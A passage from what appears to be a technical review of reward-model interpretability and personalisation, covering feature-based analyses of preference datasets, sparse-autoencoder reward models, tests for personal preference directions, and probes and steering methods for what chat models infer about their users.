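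A comparison with a fine-tuned reward model on five of the seven datasets measured how much the features miss. The features had an average AUC of 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of the pairs. Averaged across datasets, the features recovered 67 per cent of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and 84 per cent of what a regression on the full embeddings achieved. The share was 93 per cent on LMArena but only 30 per cent on HH-RLHF, so the features' descriptions miss most of what predicts choices in HH-RLHF.

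Some Community Alignment participants explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that at least one of the pair's active features matched the stated reason for 60 per cent of these explanations, compared with 33 per cent for randomly selected inactive features.

The table gives some of the associations, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Property of the reply | Change in win rate, percentage points |
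|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Gives direct, concrete suggestions | +36 |
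| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |

The datasets conflict. LMArena users vote against refusals, while HH-RLHF annotators prefer replies that deflect unethical requests. Jokes make a reply more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often train on mixtures of such datasets, which brings back the hidden context problem because the information about which dataset each comparison came from is missing.

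The figure for sustainability also shows how easily a developer could mistake a preference for a value. Three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so widespread hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the figure. In the examples Movva and colleagues inspected, somebody had asked for something like outfit ideas for a formal event and got a lecture about renting clothes. Annotators were rejecting irrelevant advice, but a reward model could still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, including in replies to people who ask about it.

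A developer who knows which rows carry an unwanted preference can change them. On LMArena, one feature picks out pairs in which one reply refuses a request and the other produces unsafe content, and users mostly chose the unsafe reply. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected replies in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where guessing gives 25. Accuracy on other subjects stayed about the same. The edited labels no longer record what those users chose, which is defensible when the aim is a shared safety standard, but it would be strange to edit Ruth's taps in this way.

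### Scoring every word

A reward model's training data can't fully explain what it rewards, because training starts from a language model that has already learned a great deal. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models with the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary, between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, as the answer. Of two models by the same developer, the one built on Google's Gemma scored forms of "love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama put "freedom" first. Both also scored some words for minority groups among the worst answers, probably because such words appear mostly in rejected replies in safety data.

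Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the starting model causes such differences. They used 54 variations of the prompt and psychologists' lists of words about agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "love" and "friends"). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The underlying language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, even before any training on human preferences.

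The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. One-word answers are far simpler than the replies an assistant writes, although longer answers optimised for high scores showed similar patterns. If the result carries over, two assistants built on different base models could weigh Ruth's marathon against her time with her father differently, even if both were trained on the same comparisons.

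### Reading and editing the internals

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build a reward model, SARM, whose score is a sum over features. They train a sparse autoencoder on a language model's middle layer, discard the later layers, and fit one weight per feature to human choices:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ.

A developer can then look up which features raised or lowered a score. For example, a feature labelled "harmful actions and advice" has a negative weight. When built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 68.4 when the researchers replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size. So the learned features help, and the readable design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. To test whether they could control the scores, the researchers changed the weight of one safety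 feature. Scores for safe replies to safety questions rose, and other scores barely changed.

A feature's label may not describe everything that activates it. For example, the texts that activate a feature labelled "ethical considerations" include a stock closing line inviting the user to ask more questions. A full explanation of one score would also be long, because each score can draw on up to 192 active features out of 65,536.

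*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to select 256 directions in a language model's activations, half of them more often active on preferred replies and half on rejected ones. A small network turns a reply's position along these directions into a score, and the language model needs no further training. On safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, the scores were 94.4 per cent accurate. Random directions reached 93.0 per cent and the full activations 94.7, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the selected directions are the ones that matter. Better evidence comes from using the reward model to filter training data for a chat model. Trained on the filtered data, the chat model preferred the safer reply in 79.9 per cent of test pairs, against 78.7 when the filter used the full activations.

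Removing features gives stronger evidence that a reward model uses them. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) targeted reward models' tendency to reward formatting. The researchers generated 500 pairs of identically worded replies, one with headings and bold type and one in plain text, and found the ten autoencoder features that responded most consistently to the difference. They then set these features to zero while the reward model ran.

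The test set had an easy version, where the right answer has the better formatting, a normal version, where both answers have the same formatting, and a hard version, where the wrong answer has the better formatting. Averaged over six Llama-based reward models, the intervention raised accuracy by 7.3 points on the hard version, but lowered it by 5.1 points on the easy version and by about 1 point on the normal version. One would expect this pattern if the intervention mostly removed a formatting shortcut. As a control, the researchers subtracted the average activation difference between formatted and plain replies, without using an autoencoder. Overall accuracy was then between 48 and 60 per cent, so the average difference evidently contained much more than formatting. The autoencoder method also worked on a Gemma-based model and, in a smaller test, against a bias towards politeness.

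Whether formatting is a bias depends on the question. Formatting shouldn't make a wrong answer to a math problem look right, but the Community Alignment participants who chose lists over prose may have found lists easier to read. Sun and colleagues' edit removes the effect of formatting in both cases.

### Separating the shared part from the personal part

All of these methods examine one score for everybody. The personalised models in the previous section have weights for each user, but a single list of weights mixes what a user shares with everyone else and what is particular to them. Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, separates the two. It keeps LoRe's shared directions V and writes each user's weights as a population term w̄ plus a personal deviation δ:

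r = e(x, y) · V · (w̄ + δ).

In the earlier example, Ruth's weights on brevity, thoroughness and warmth were (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). If the population's weights are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), her deviation δ is (0.5, −0.5, 0). With the population weights alone, the long reply scores 1.4 higher than the short one, and the model predicts that she picks the short one with probability 0.20. Adding her deviation restores the earlier prediction of 0.83. A simple way to test whether personalisation improves the predictions is to set every δ to zero and see how much worse they get.

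Training fits V, w̄ and all the deviations together. It minimises the Bradley–Terry loss plus

λₚ‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ · (the average of ‖Vδ‖² over users),

where the second penalty keeps a deviation small unless the user's choices support it. Unlike LoRe's, the weights can be negative.

Eldagla and colleagues tested Reward Basis Decomposition on 200 English-speaking participants from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. They started from an existing reward model that was right on 64.0 per cent of held-out pairs, and their method improved on this by 3.0 percentage points. Setting every deviation from the shared direction to zero lowered accuracy by only 0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs. The whole improvement therefore came from fitting the shared direction to this population.

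The researchers checked several ways they might have missed a personal effect. Removing the penalty on deviations made no difference, and neither did looking only at people with more than 200 or 250 comparisons. They also froze the shared parts and fitted a deviation for each of 60 new people. This lowered accuracy from 66.6 to 65.4 per cent with five comparisons per person, and accuracy was still lower, at 66.1 per cent, with 50.

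In PRISM, too, a direction fitted to a person's own choices predicted that person's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else's. This null result would be weak evidence on its own, because PRISM has about a tenth as much data per person, with a median of 15 held-out comparisons per person across 1,029 people.

LoRe scored 3.2 points lower than the starting model on Community Alignment. It was right on 99.5 per cent of its training pairs but only 61 per cent of new ones, which means it had largely memorised the training data.

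A preprocessing bug caused LoRe's much higher published accuracies. The released code stored each chosen reply as plain text and each rejected reply as a list, so the rejected replies reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A reward model could get nearly every pair right by rewarding the absence of brackets. The held-out pairs had the same flaw, so the usual test didn't expose it. After Eldagla and colleagues fixed the formatting, accuracy fell from about 98 to about 59 per cent, no better than the starting model. They also found that the code mistakenly used an internal column of the network instead of the pretrained reward direction. In correspondence, Bose and colleagues confirmed the effect of the preprocessing bug.

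### How much the null result rules out

A method that finds no personal preferences may be bad at finding them. To test for this, Eldagla and colleagues built a synthetic population of 60 users, each with likes and dislikes along ten concepts. The users disagreed about which reply was better in 37 per cent of the reply pairs. On one split of the data, a single shared direction predicted 52 per cent of choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91 per cent. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 points more accurate than another user's. The method can evidently recover personal preferences when they are strong, though it matched only about half of the users to the right direction.

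A second test planted a preference in PRISM's real data. It removed users' existing preferences along one direction in the embedding space and gave two groups of users opposite preferences along it. Accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent with 15 comparisons per user, so PRISM's small amount of data per person is enough to detect a signal of this kind.

The planted signal was large, however, at half the typical distance between two replies. If that distance were spread evenly over the embedding's 4,096 dimensions, two replies would differ by about a sixty-fourth of it along any one direction, so the signal would be roughly thirty times larger than an ordinary difference along that direction.

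Both tests also generated the preferences from the embeddings, so they show that the method finds personal directions if the embeddings contain them. They can't show whether the embeddings preserve what real people disagree about. The embeddings come from a reward model trained to predict pooled choices, and that training may have done little to preserve this information. The null result is good evidence against large, simple personal differences in these embeddings, but Eldagla and colleagues say that weaker or differently encoded preferences could remain.

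### Concept directions depend on who wrote the examples

The shared direction improved predictions. To find out what it rewards, Eldagla and colleagues compared it with directions for eleven named concepts, such as confidence and formatting. They made each concept direction by having a language model write pairs of replies that differ only in that concept, then taking the difference between the average embeddings. They measured alignment by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The shared direction aligned with seven of the concepts more than random directions would, but the cosines were only between 0.03 and 0.08 in absolute value.

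They then had two language models write examples for six concepts from identical instructions. The directions computed from the two sets of examples had an average cosine of 0.67, which should be close to 1 if a concept's name determines its direction. The cosine was 0.93 for formatting but −0.25 for repetition, so a reward model that seemed to favour repetition when measured with one model's examples could seem to penalise it when measured with the other's. Directions computed from two halves of the same model's examples had cosines between 0.85 and 0.99, so noise doesn't explain the disagreement. Both sets of examples for repetition also looked correct on inspection.

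The disagreement between the two versions is much larger than the alignments the researchers were trying to measure. They recommend that anyone reporting such an alignment either name the model that wrote the examples or average the direction over several models. The same advice applies to steering vectors made from contrasting texts.

The shared direction also depends on which participants it is fitted to. When the researchers split 941 participants into two halves and fitted a direction to each, the cosine between the two directions was only 0.37. Yet the scores they gave to replies correlated at 0.92, and they predicted the choices about equally well. Two reward models can therefore score replies very similarly and still look quite different to someone comparing their internals with a list of concepts.

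### Two results on personalisation from the same dataset

Movva and colleagues did find a gain from personalising on Community Alignment. They first estimated how much each feature's weight varies between people, using the model

βₐ ~ N(β, τ²),

where βₐ is the weight for person a, β is the average weight and τ is the spread. The feature with the largest spread was prose instead of lists, with an average of −0.37 and a τ of 0.42. Most people therefore prefer lists, but an estimated 18 per cent prefer prose. No other feature had a τ above 0.22.

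They then fitted a shared model to people with few annotations, and adjusted only the prose weight for each of the more active participants. With 16 conversations per person, AUC on that person's other conversations rose by up to 1.1 per cent. When only a few conversations were used, choosing those whose replies differed most in prose worked better than choosing at random.

| | Movva and colleagues | Eldagla and colleagues |
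|---|---|---|
| People | Participants with at least 100 annotations | 200 participants with at least 50 comparisons |
| Data per person | 1 to 16 conversations | Median of 225 comparisons; 5 to 50 for new people |
| Description of a reply pair | 32 readable features and length | 4,096 numbers from a reward model |
| What varies by person | One weight, for prose instead of lists | Weights on up to 20 learned directions |
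| Shared baseline | Regression on the readable features and length | Shared direction fitted to reward-model embeddings |
| Gain from personalising | Up to 1.1 per cent in AUC | No reliable gain in accuracy |

The amount of data is an unlikely explanation. Each choice among four replies implies up to three comparisons, so 16 conversations could supply 48 or more. Eldagla and colleagues found no gain with 50 comparisons per new person or with more than 200 per known person.

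A more plausible explanation is the number of things each method has to learn. Movva and colleagues had already identified where people differ most. They had to estimate only one number per person, and they used the spread across the population to judge how far to trust it. Eldagla and colleagues' method has to discover the directions of disagreement and then fit several weights for each person under one common penalty. A small but real difference in how much people like lists could get lost in the noise from the other weights. However, Movva and colleagues selected their feature by analysing the same dataset, which may inflate their gain a little.

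The baselines and measures differ too. On Community Alignment, the readable features reach an AUC of 0.687 and a fine-tuned reward model reaches 0.769, so Movva and colleagues' shared model left more room for improvement. AUC can also rise when accuracy doesn't, because moving a prediction from 0.6 to 0.8 may improve the ranking of the pairs without changing the predicted winner.

The two results are therefore compatible, since a general-purpose method could easily miss a gain of about one per cent from the most divisive feature. Giving Eldagla and colleagues' participants a personal weight for prose, on top of their stronger shared direction, would test whether the gain remains with a better baseline.

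Neither experiment settles whether personalising values would help. The spread for sustainability was 0.22, about half the spread for prose, and the weight on it varied with people's politics. Movva and colleagues kept such features the same for everyone because they worried that personalising them would create echo chambers.

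## Probing and editing what a chat model infers about its user

A reward model learns about Ruth only from her choices, but a chat model can also infer things from whatever she types. If she mentions an overdraft, it may suggest a cheaper hotel without explaining why. Researchers have tried to read and change such inferences in the model's activations. Most of this work concerns demographic attributes such as age and income.

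### A dashboard for the model's inferences

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. For training data, they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given attribute, which produced between 2,900 and 4,500 labelled conversations per attribute. Their reading probes used the activations after a prompt asking the model about the user, and were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time. Their control probes used the activations at the end of the user's own message, and were right 91 to 96 per cent of the time. The researchers used the control probes for steering.

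A dashboard beside the chat window displayed the readings in real time. Users could also change a reading, and the system then steered the model to match. In a user study, participants appreciated seeing the readings and felt more in control, and the dashboard helped them expose biased behaviour.

With a dashboard like this, Ruth could see that the model had inferred that she was a student and correct it, but the correction would last only for that conversation. The study doesn't establish what the probes were detecting, because people can appreciate a display even if some of its readings are wrong.

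### Floor, ceiling and headroom

An accuracy of 94 per cent seems like strong evidence that the model represents the user's gender. But someone who writes "my husband and I" has given a strong hint in the text, and a probe could score well by detecting such phrases. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe's score with two reference points:

- The **floor** is the score that a simple description of the input already allows. For conversations, Garg used the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of characters, with no language model involved.
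- The **ceiling** is the best score that anything could reach from the full input.

The **headroom** is the ceiling minus the floor. The share of it that a probe recovers is

U = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For gender, the floor was 0.92 and the reading probe's accuracy was 0.94. Nobody knows the ceiling for these conversations, so Garg set it to 1. The headroom is then 0.08, and the probe scored 0.02 above the floor, so U is 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25.

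For comparison, other researchers trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones, using statements about which of two numbers is larger, and tested it on Spanish–English translations. It scored 0.97, only a little higher than the gender probe. But a classifier given only the wording scored 0.49, which is no better than guessing, so wording explains almost none of the probe's success, and U is 0.48 / 0.51 = 0.94.

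The model computes its activations from the conversation, so they contain no more information about the user than the conversation does. A probe that beats the floor therefore shows that the model has made this information easier to extract, either through computation or knowledge from its training.

With so little headroom, a difference of one or two points changes U a great deal. Garg therefore compared the accuracies for user attributes directly:

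| Attribute | Always guessing the most common group | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

All four reading probes fall within the 95 per cent confidence interval of the wording classifier, and all four control probes score below it. The classifier did about as well, at 0.91 to 0.98, when it was given only the user's messages, so the clues were in what the role-played user wrote. Some of these clues were specific to the model playing the user, since a classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations was only 76 to 90 per cent accurate on Llama-2-Chat's.

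Garg concludes that the published accuracies cannot establish that the model has a user representation, but that this is not evidence that it lacks one. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generated the conversations to reflect each attribute, so a word counter would score highly, as would a model with a detailed representation of its user. A better test would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

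*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) comes close to such a test, because it uses real conversations from PRISM. Models struggled to infer users' demographics from these conversations, whether the researchers asked them directly or trained linear probes. In high-stakes scenarios, the models' answers often differed between demographic groups by a statistically significant but small amount. The differences came mainly from what people had talked about. So an assistant that treats two real users differently may be responding to their topics without having inferred anything about who they are.

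### What happens after the user has said who they are

Another way to deal with the wording problem is to control what the user reveals. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) wrote 14,000 conversations from templates. The user either states an attribute at the start ("Hello I am a 16-year-old") or states none, then makes six rounds of requests about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The items in these requests are either neutral or stereotypical of some group.

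The researchers trained probes on the introductions alone, which reached 100 per cent accuracy in all three models tested. This is unsurprising, since the introductions state the user's identity. Later in the conversation, stereotypical items moved the probes' readings towards the matching group when users had not stated their identity, especially for gender and race. For some groups, this happened even when users had stated a different identity. In one example, Gemma 2 9B comes to treat a man as a woman after he asks about clothing design and other hobbies stereotypical of women. Using the probe's weights to steer the activations towards the stated identity counteracted the stereotypes.

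This is a problem for anyone who wants to correct an assistant by telling it something once. If Ruth says at the start that she is an engineer, later mentions of school runs and casseroles could weaken its effect.

A probe can also become less reliable during a conversation. By the last round, the probe for age was right only 67 per cent of the time in OLMo 2 7B, an open model. Neplenbroek and colleagues also measured which age group the model gave the highest probability after the words "I think the age of this user is", and it was still the stated group in about 90 per cent of conversations. The model had evidently kept most of the information, but the probe had become worse at detecting it.

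One possible reason comes from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), which studied directions for concepts such as factuality. A direction could flip during a conversation, so that information represented as factual at the start was represented as non-factual later. This happened even when the model was only given a script written by a different model. If directions for user attributes behave the same way, a dashboard with fixed probes could show Ruth wrong readings in a long conversation, and her corrections could push the model the wrong way.

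In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six common cues for conveying the same persona, such as giving a name or stating the attribute outright, across seven language models and four writing and advice tasks. Results from the six cues were highly correlated overall, but they varied enough to change conclusions about which groups a model treats differently.

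### Belief Self-Distillation

The probes so far learn from labels that say who the user is. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* uses the model's own answers as labels. If the model takes Ruth for a student, the correct reading is "student", even though she isn't one. The method has four steps:

1. Show the model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether their income is low, middle or high. Ask each question in at least four layouts, with the options in different positions, and average the probabilities. The result is the model's revealed belief, meaning what its answers show it assumes about the user.
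2. Run the model on the conversation alone and take its activations h at one layer, which are 4,096 numbers. Multiply them by a matrix A to get a vector v of 128 numbers.
3. Take a second copy of the model and give it the question without the conversation. Multiply v by another matrix, B, and add the result to the copy's activations.
4. Adjust A and B until the copy's answers match the revealed belief. The model's own weights never change.

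The loss in the last step is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(b ‖ b̂) = Σ b log(b / b̂),

where b is the revealed belief, b̂ is the copy's answer, and the sum runs over the options. Suppose the model, having read the conversation, gives low, middle and high income probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Before training, the copy might answer 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, for a loss of 0.59. If training moves its answer to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.03. Since the copy never sees the conversation, it can only get closer if v carries the relevant information.

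The researchers trained A and B for each of their three models, using 50,000 texts from real chatbot conversations and adversarial prompts. The questions covered 13 attributes.

A drawback of forced-choice questions is that the model has to pick an option even if nothing in the conversation bears on it. On average, 72 to 78 per cent of the question layouts produced the most common answer for the same conversation. The answers the researchers treat as beliefs therefore depend partly on how they asked the question.

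### Probes trained on stated cues fail on natural conversations

To compare their labels with the usual kind, the researchers also trained probes in the style of Neplenbroek and colleagues. They put a cue such as "I don't have much money" before an unrelated request and trained the probes to detect the cue. The table shows macro-F1 scores for Llama-3.1-8B. Macro-F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and gives rare values of an attribute as much weight as common ones. Guessing scores about 0.34.

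| Probe trained on | Tested on stated cues | Tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cues | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Revealed beliefs, from the full activations | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Revealed beliefs, from the 128 numbers | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The cue-trained probes' scores dropped from 0.98 to about 0.40 in the other two models, so a near-perfect score on stated cues is weak evidence that a probe will work in an ordinary conversation.

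The drop may overstate the difference because the definition of a correct answer also changes. Cue-trained probes learn what the user stated, but in the natural conversations the correct answer is the one the model gives when asked, which is the kind of answer the other probes were trained on. Still, the other probes also did fairly well on stated cues, while the cue-trained probes did badly on natural conversations.

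By Garg's standard, the score of 0.70 also needs a baseline. The researchers compared it with probes on random vectors, which scored 0.32, but not with a classifier given only the wording. Some revealed beliefs may be easy to predict from a few words. Changing the 128 numbers gives better evidence that the model uses them.

### Editing a belief

To change the model's belief about a user's income from middle to low, the researchers made a steering vector from v, using the usual difference between averages, and added it to the activations through B. They compared this with ordinary steering, which uses the full activations, and with random vectors. They tested 86 such changes on 50 conversations each. The table shows how often the model's answer changed to the intended one.

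| Model | Edit through v and B | Ordinary steering | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The method works far better than ordinary steering in Llama, but its advantage is much smaller in Qwen, where random vectors succeed more than a quarter of the time. Success also depends on which inferred attribute is edited. Edits to how much the user trusts AI worked at least 86 per cent of the time in every model, while edits to the user's continent worked only 18 per cent of the time in Qwen.

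The matrix B is important to the method. With the same v and the same edit, the trained B did better than a random matrix on 85 of the 86 changes in Llama, 62 in Qwen and 71 in OLMo.

Editing one attribute can also have unintended effects on others. In Llama, an edit changed the model's answers about the 12 other attributes 37 per cent of the time on average. Some of these changes could be reasonable, since inferring that a user is poor might also affect the estimate of their education. But some attributes are hardly separate in the activations. The directions for trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors, interaction style and good or bad intent had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, so a user can't change one without changing the rest. If Ruth corrected her income on a dashboard built this way, she would have to recheck all the other readings.

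These success rates come from the same kind of multiple-choice question that the method was trained on, which gives the method an advantage over ordinary steering and makes the rates weaker evidence about ordinary replies. The researchers do give examples of changed replies, such as cheaper travel suggestions after they lowered the user's inferred income. They also found that what a model infers about a user's intentions affects how often it refuses harmful requests.

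### Could the vector serve as a memory?

A list of 128 numbers would be easy to save and add back during Ruth's next conversation. The researchers leave testing this to future work, and their results suggest some difficulties.

The vectors for different users are very similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. Most of each vector describes a default user, whom the probes classify as a man from Europe with a middle income, no political leaning, a neutral mood and good intentions. Only the classification of good intentions had high confidence. A small part of Ruth's vector distinguishes her from this default.

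A saved vector is also specific to one model. The three models represent users in similar ways, so the researchers tried converting vectors from one model to another with a rotation and a change of scale. In conversations where the two models had inferred different things about the user, the second model's probe gave the first model's inference 53 to 54 per cent of the time after conversion, compared with 30 per cent for a random rotation. If Ruth's provider switched models, much of the information about her in the vector could be lost.

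She also couldn't read the vector without the probes, and these cover only the 13 attributes that the researchers chose in advance.

### From a cue to a recommendation

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) used film recommendations to test whether a model's inferences about its user affect its ordinary answers. They wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, each ending with a request for five films. In one conversation of each pair, the user drops hints associated with a group, such as mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration. In the other, the hints are neutral. The study covered nine groups defined by race, gender or age, with 50 pairs per group, and tested five open models.

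For each pair, the researchers subtracted the activations after the neutral conversation from those after the one with hints. They measured the size of the difference relative to the activations for the bare request:

s = ‖h(hints) − h(neutral)‖ / ‖h(request alone)‖.

They then checked whether pairs with a larger s also had a larger change in the recommended films, and found correlations as high as 0.87. Hints associated with Black users or with children changed the recommendations of all five models, and s predicted the size of those changes well. Hints associated with white users never had a significant effect on the films, and the correlations for these hints were weak.

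Next, they tried to remove the effect by averaging the activation differences for one attribute into a direction and removing that direction while the model was answering, much as amnesic probing does, though often at more than full strength. Each conversation contained hints about two attributes, so they could check whether removing one affected the other. They measured the share of recommended films that were stereotypical of a group. In seven of 18 settings, the share for the targeted attribute fell significantly, and in three of those seven the share for the other attribute stayed the same. The clearest success was in Mistral-7B, where removing the gender direction lowered the share of gender-stereotyped films by 17 percentage points and barely affected the share stereotyped by race. In Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction also removed much of the effect of age.

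Ruth herself could instead ask the model to ignore demographics. Removing a direction usually worked better than asking, on an overall measure of how much the recommendations changed. Asking sometimes moved Mistral's recommendations further towards the stereotype.

The experiment shows that hints change the model's activations and that these changes affect which films it recommends. Yan and colleagues avoid saying that the model infers who the user is. A hint about Kwanzaa also introduces a topic, and a model could recommend films related to that topic without any belief about the user's race. The results for PRISM conversations in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* make this a serious possibility. Similarly, if a model replies more gently after Ruth mentions the hospital, it may have inferred that she is caring for someone, or it may only be responding to the subject of hospitals.

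Some of these effects are welcome. If there are hints that the user is a child, recommending children's films may be appropriate, and removing the age direction would also remove that behavior.

### Preference Heads

All of these experiments start from named attributes. In *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked instead for the parts of a model that help it write like a particular person. They studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A model with eight billion parameters has about a thousand. "Preference" here refers to the user's style and subject matter, not the model's own preferences, which other researchers probe for separately.

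The model receives a task x, such as writing a headline for an article, and a profile u made from the person's past activity. The researchers know what the person actually wrote, y*. They measure how improbable the model finds that text:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(y*ₜ | x, u, the earlier tokens of y*),

where T is the number of tokens. Then they switch off one head and measure L again. The head's Preference Contribution Score is the average increase:

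PCS(head) = average of [L without the head − L with it].

If switching off a head raises L from 2.0 to 2.3, the head's score is 0.3, and the typical probability of each token the person wrote drops from about 0.14 to 0.10. The heads with the highest scores are the Preference Heads. The researchers can select them for each user or for groups of users with similar profiles.

To make the output more personal, they run the model twice for every token, once as normal and once with the Preference Heads suppressed. Each run gives every possible next token a score, and the method combines the two:

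new score = (1 + γ) · (score with the heads) − γ · (score without them).

Suppose two words both score 2 in the normal run, and suppressing the heads lowers the first word's score to 1 but leaves the second's at 2. If γ is 1, the first word's new score is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, and the second's is still 2. The method strengthens whatever the heads contribute, so between those two words, the first one's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73.

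### Mixed results, and a missing control

The researchers tested the method on LaMP, a set of tasks in which a model must match what a particular person wrote or chose. They compared it with three other methods that also combine two sets of scores but were designed for purposes such as factual accuracy. Each cell below gives the result for Preference Heads, followed by the best result from the other three. ROUGE-1 measures overlap with the person's own words.

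| Task | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.179 / 0.177 | 0.163 / 0.164 | 0.154 / 0.136 |
| Titles of scholarly papers (ROUGE-1) | 0.324 / 0.401 | 0.407 / 0.431 | 0.398 / 0.438 |
| Paraphrased tweets (ROUGE-1) | 0.339 / 0.337 | 0.353 / 0.359 | 0.344 / 0.341 |
| Choosing which paper to cite (accuracy) | 0.636 / 0.624 | 0.693 / 0.679 | – |
| Tagging films (accuracy) | 0.461 / 0.464 | 0.390 / 0.241 | – |

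With Qwen, Preference Heads did much better at tagging films, and with Mistral it did somewhat better at headlines. Most other differences are small, but on scholarly titles it had the lowest ROUGE-1 of the four methods with every model. Perhaps strengthening the author's habits lowers the score there because a paper's title depends more on the paper than on its author's style.

Annotators compared 100 pairs of headlines and judged that the one produced with Preference Heads fitted the person's profile better in 40 per cent of cases, and the one from a rival method in 34 per cent. With so few headlines, that gap could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues report no scores for the same models without any of these methods, so it is unclear whether the technique improves on ordinary output.

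It is also unclear whether the heads are specific to the person. A head that helps the model copy names from an article into a headline would get a high score, because removing it makes any good headline less probable. The obvious control is to swap profiles. Suppose switching off a head raises L on Ruth's texts by 0.30 when the model has her profile, and by 0.28 when it has a stranger's. Only 0.02 of the score then depends on the profile being hers. Zhang and colleagues didn't run this control. They compared their heads with randomly chosen heads and random masks, and the random heads gave worse results. That shows the selected heads matter for the tasks, but heads that help with all writing would also do better than random ones.

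The sets of heads selected for each user hardly overlapped, which counts against that explanation, because heads that help with all writing should be selected for nearly everyone. But the sets could also differ because people write about different subjects, or because a score based on one person's texts is noisy. Splitting each person's texts in half and selecting heads from each half would help show whether the heads are personal, since personal heads should appear in both sets.

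### Which attributes researchers have recovered

The table below lists the attributes these methods cover, except for Preference Heads, which have no labels. The evidence varies a lot, and much of the evidence for the first row comes from conversations that state the attribute or were written to suggest it.

| What it describes | Attributes |
|---|---|
| The person's background | Age, gender, race, continent, education, income or socioeconomic status |
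| Their politics | Left, right, centre, green or apolitical |
| Their attitude to the assistant | Trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors, interaction style |
| How they think and feel in the conversation | Emotional state, complexity of reasoning, preferred kind of evidence |
| What they want from the conversation | Good or bad intent; seeking truth, confirmation or persuasion |

Only the last row contains goals, and they are very general and apply to a single conversation. The preferred kind of evidence is a preference. None of the attributes is a value, although political orientation is related to values. The genre probe in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* came closest to personal taste, but it did only slightly better than a probe trained on shuffled labels.

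The models may well represent more than this, since researchers mostly looked for attributes with a short list of possible answers. Belief Self-Distillation could cover Ruth's father only if someone had written a multiple-choice question about caring for a parent. Decoders trained on revealed beliefs avoid the fixed list by answering questions about the user in words.

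## Decoders that describe a model's picture of its user in words

Researchers cannot label in advance every attribute a user might have, such as caring for a parent or hiding a pregnancy from an employer, so they cannot train a probe for each one. *LatentQA* points out that probes output only a number or a single token, and proposes training a second language model to answer open-ended questions about the first model's activations.

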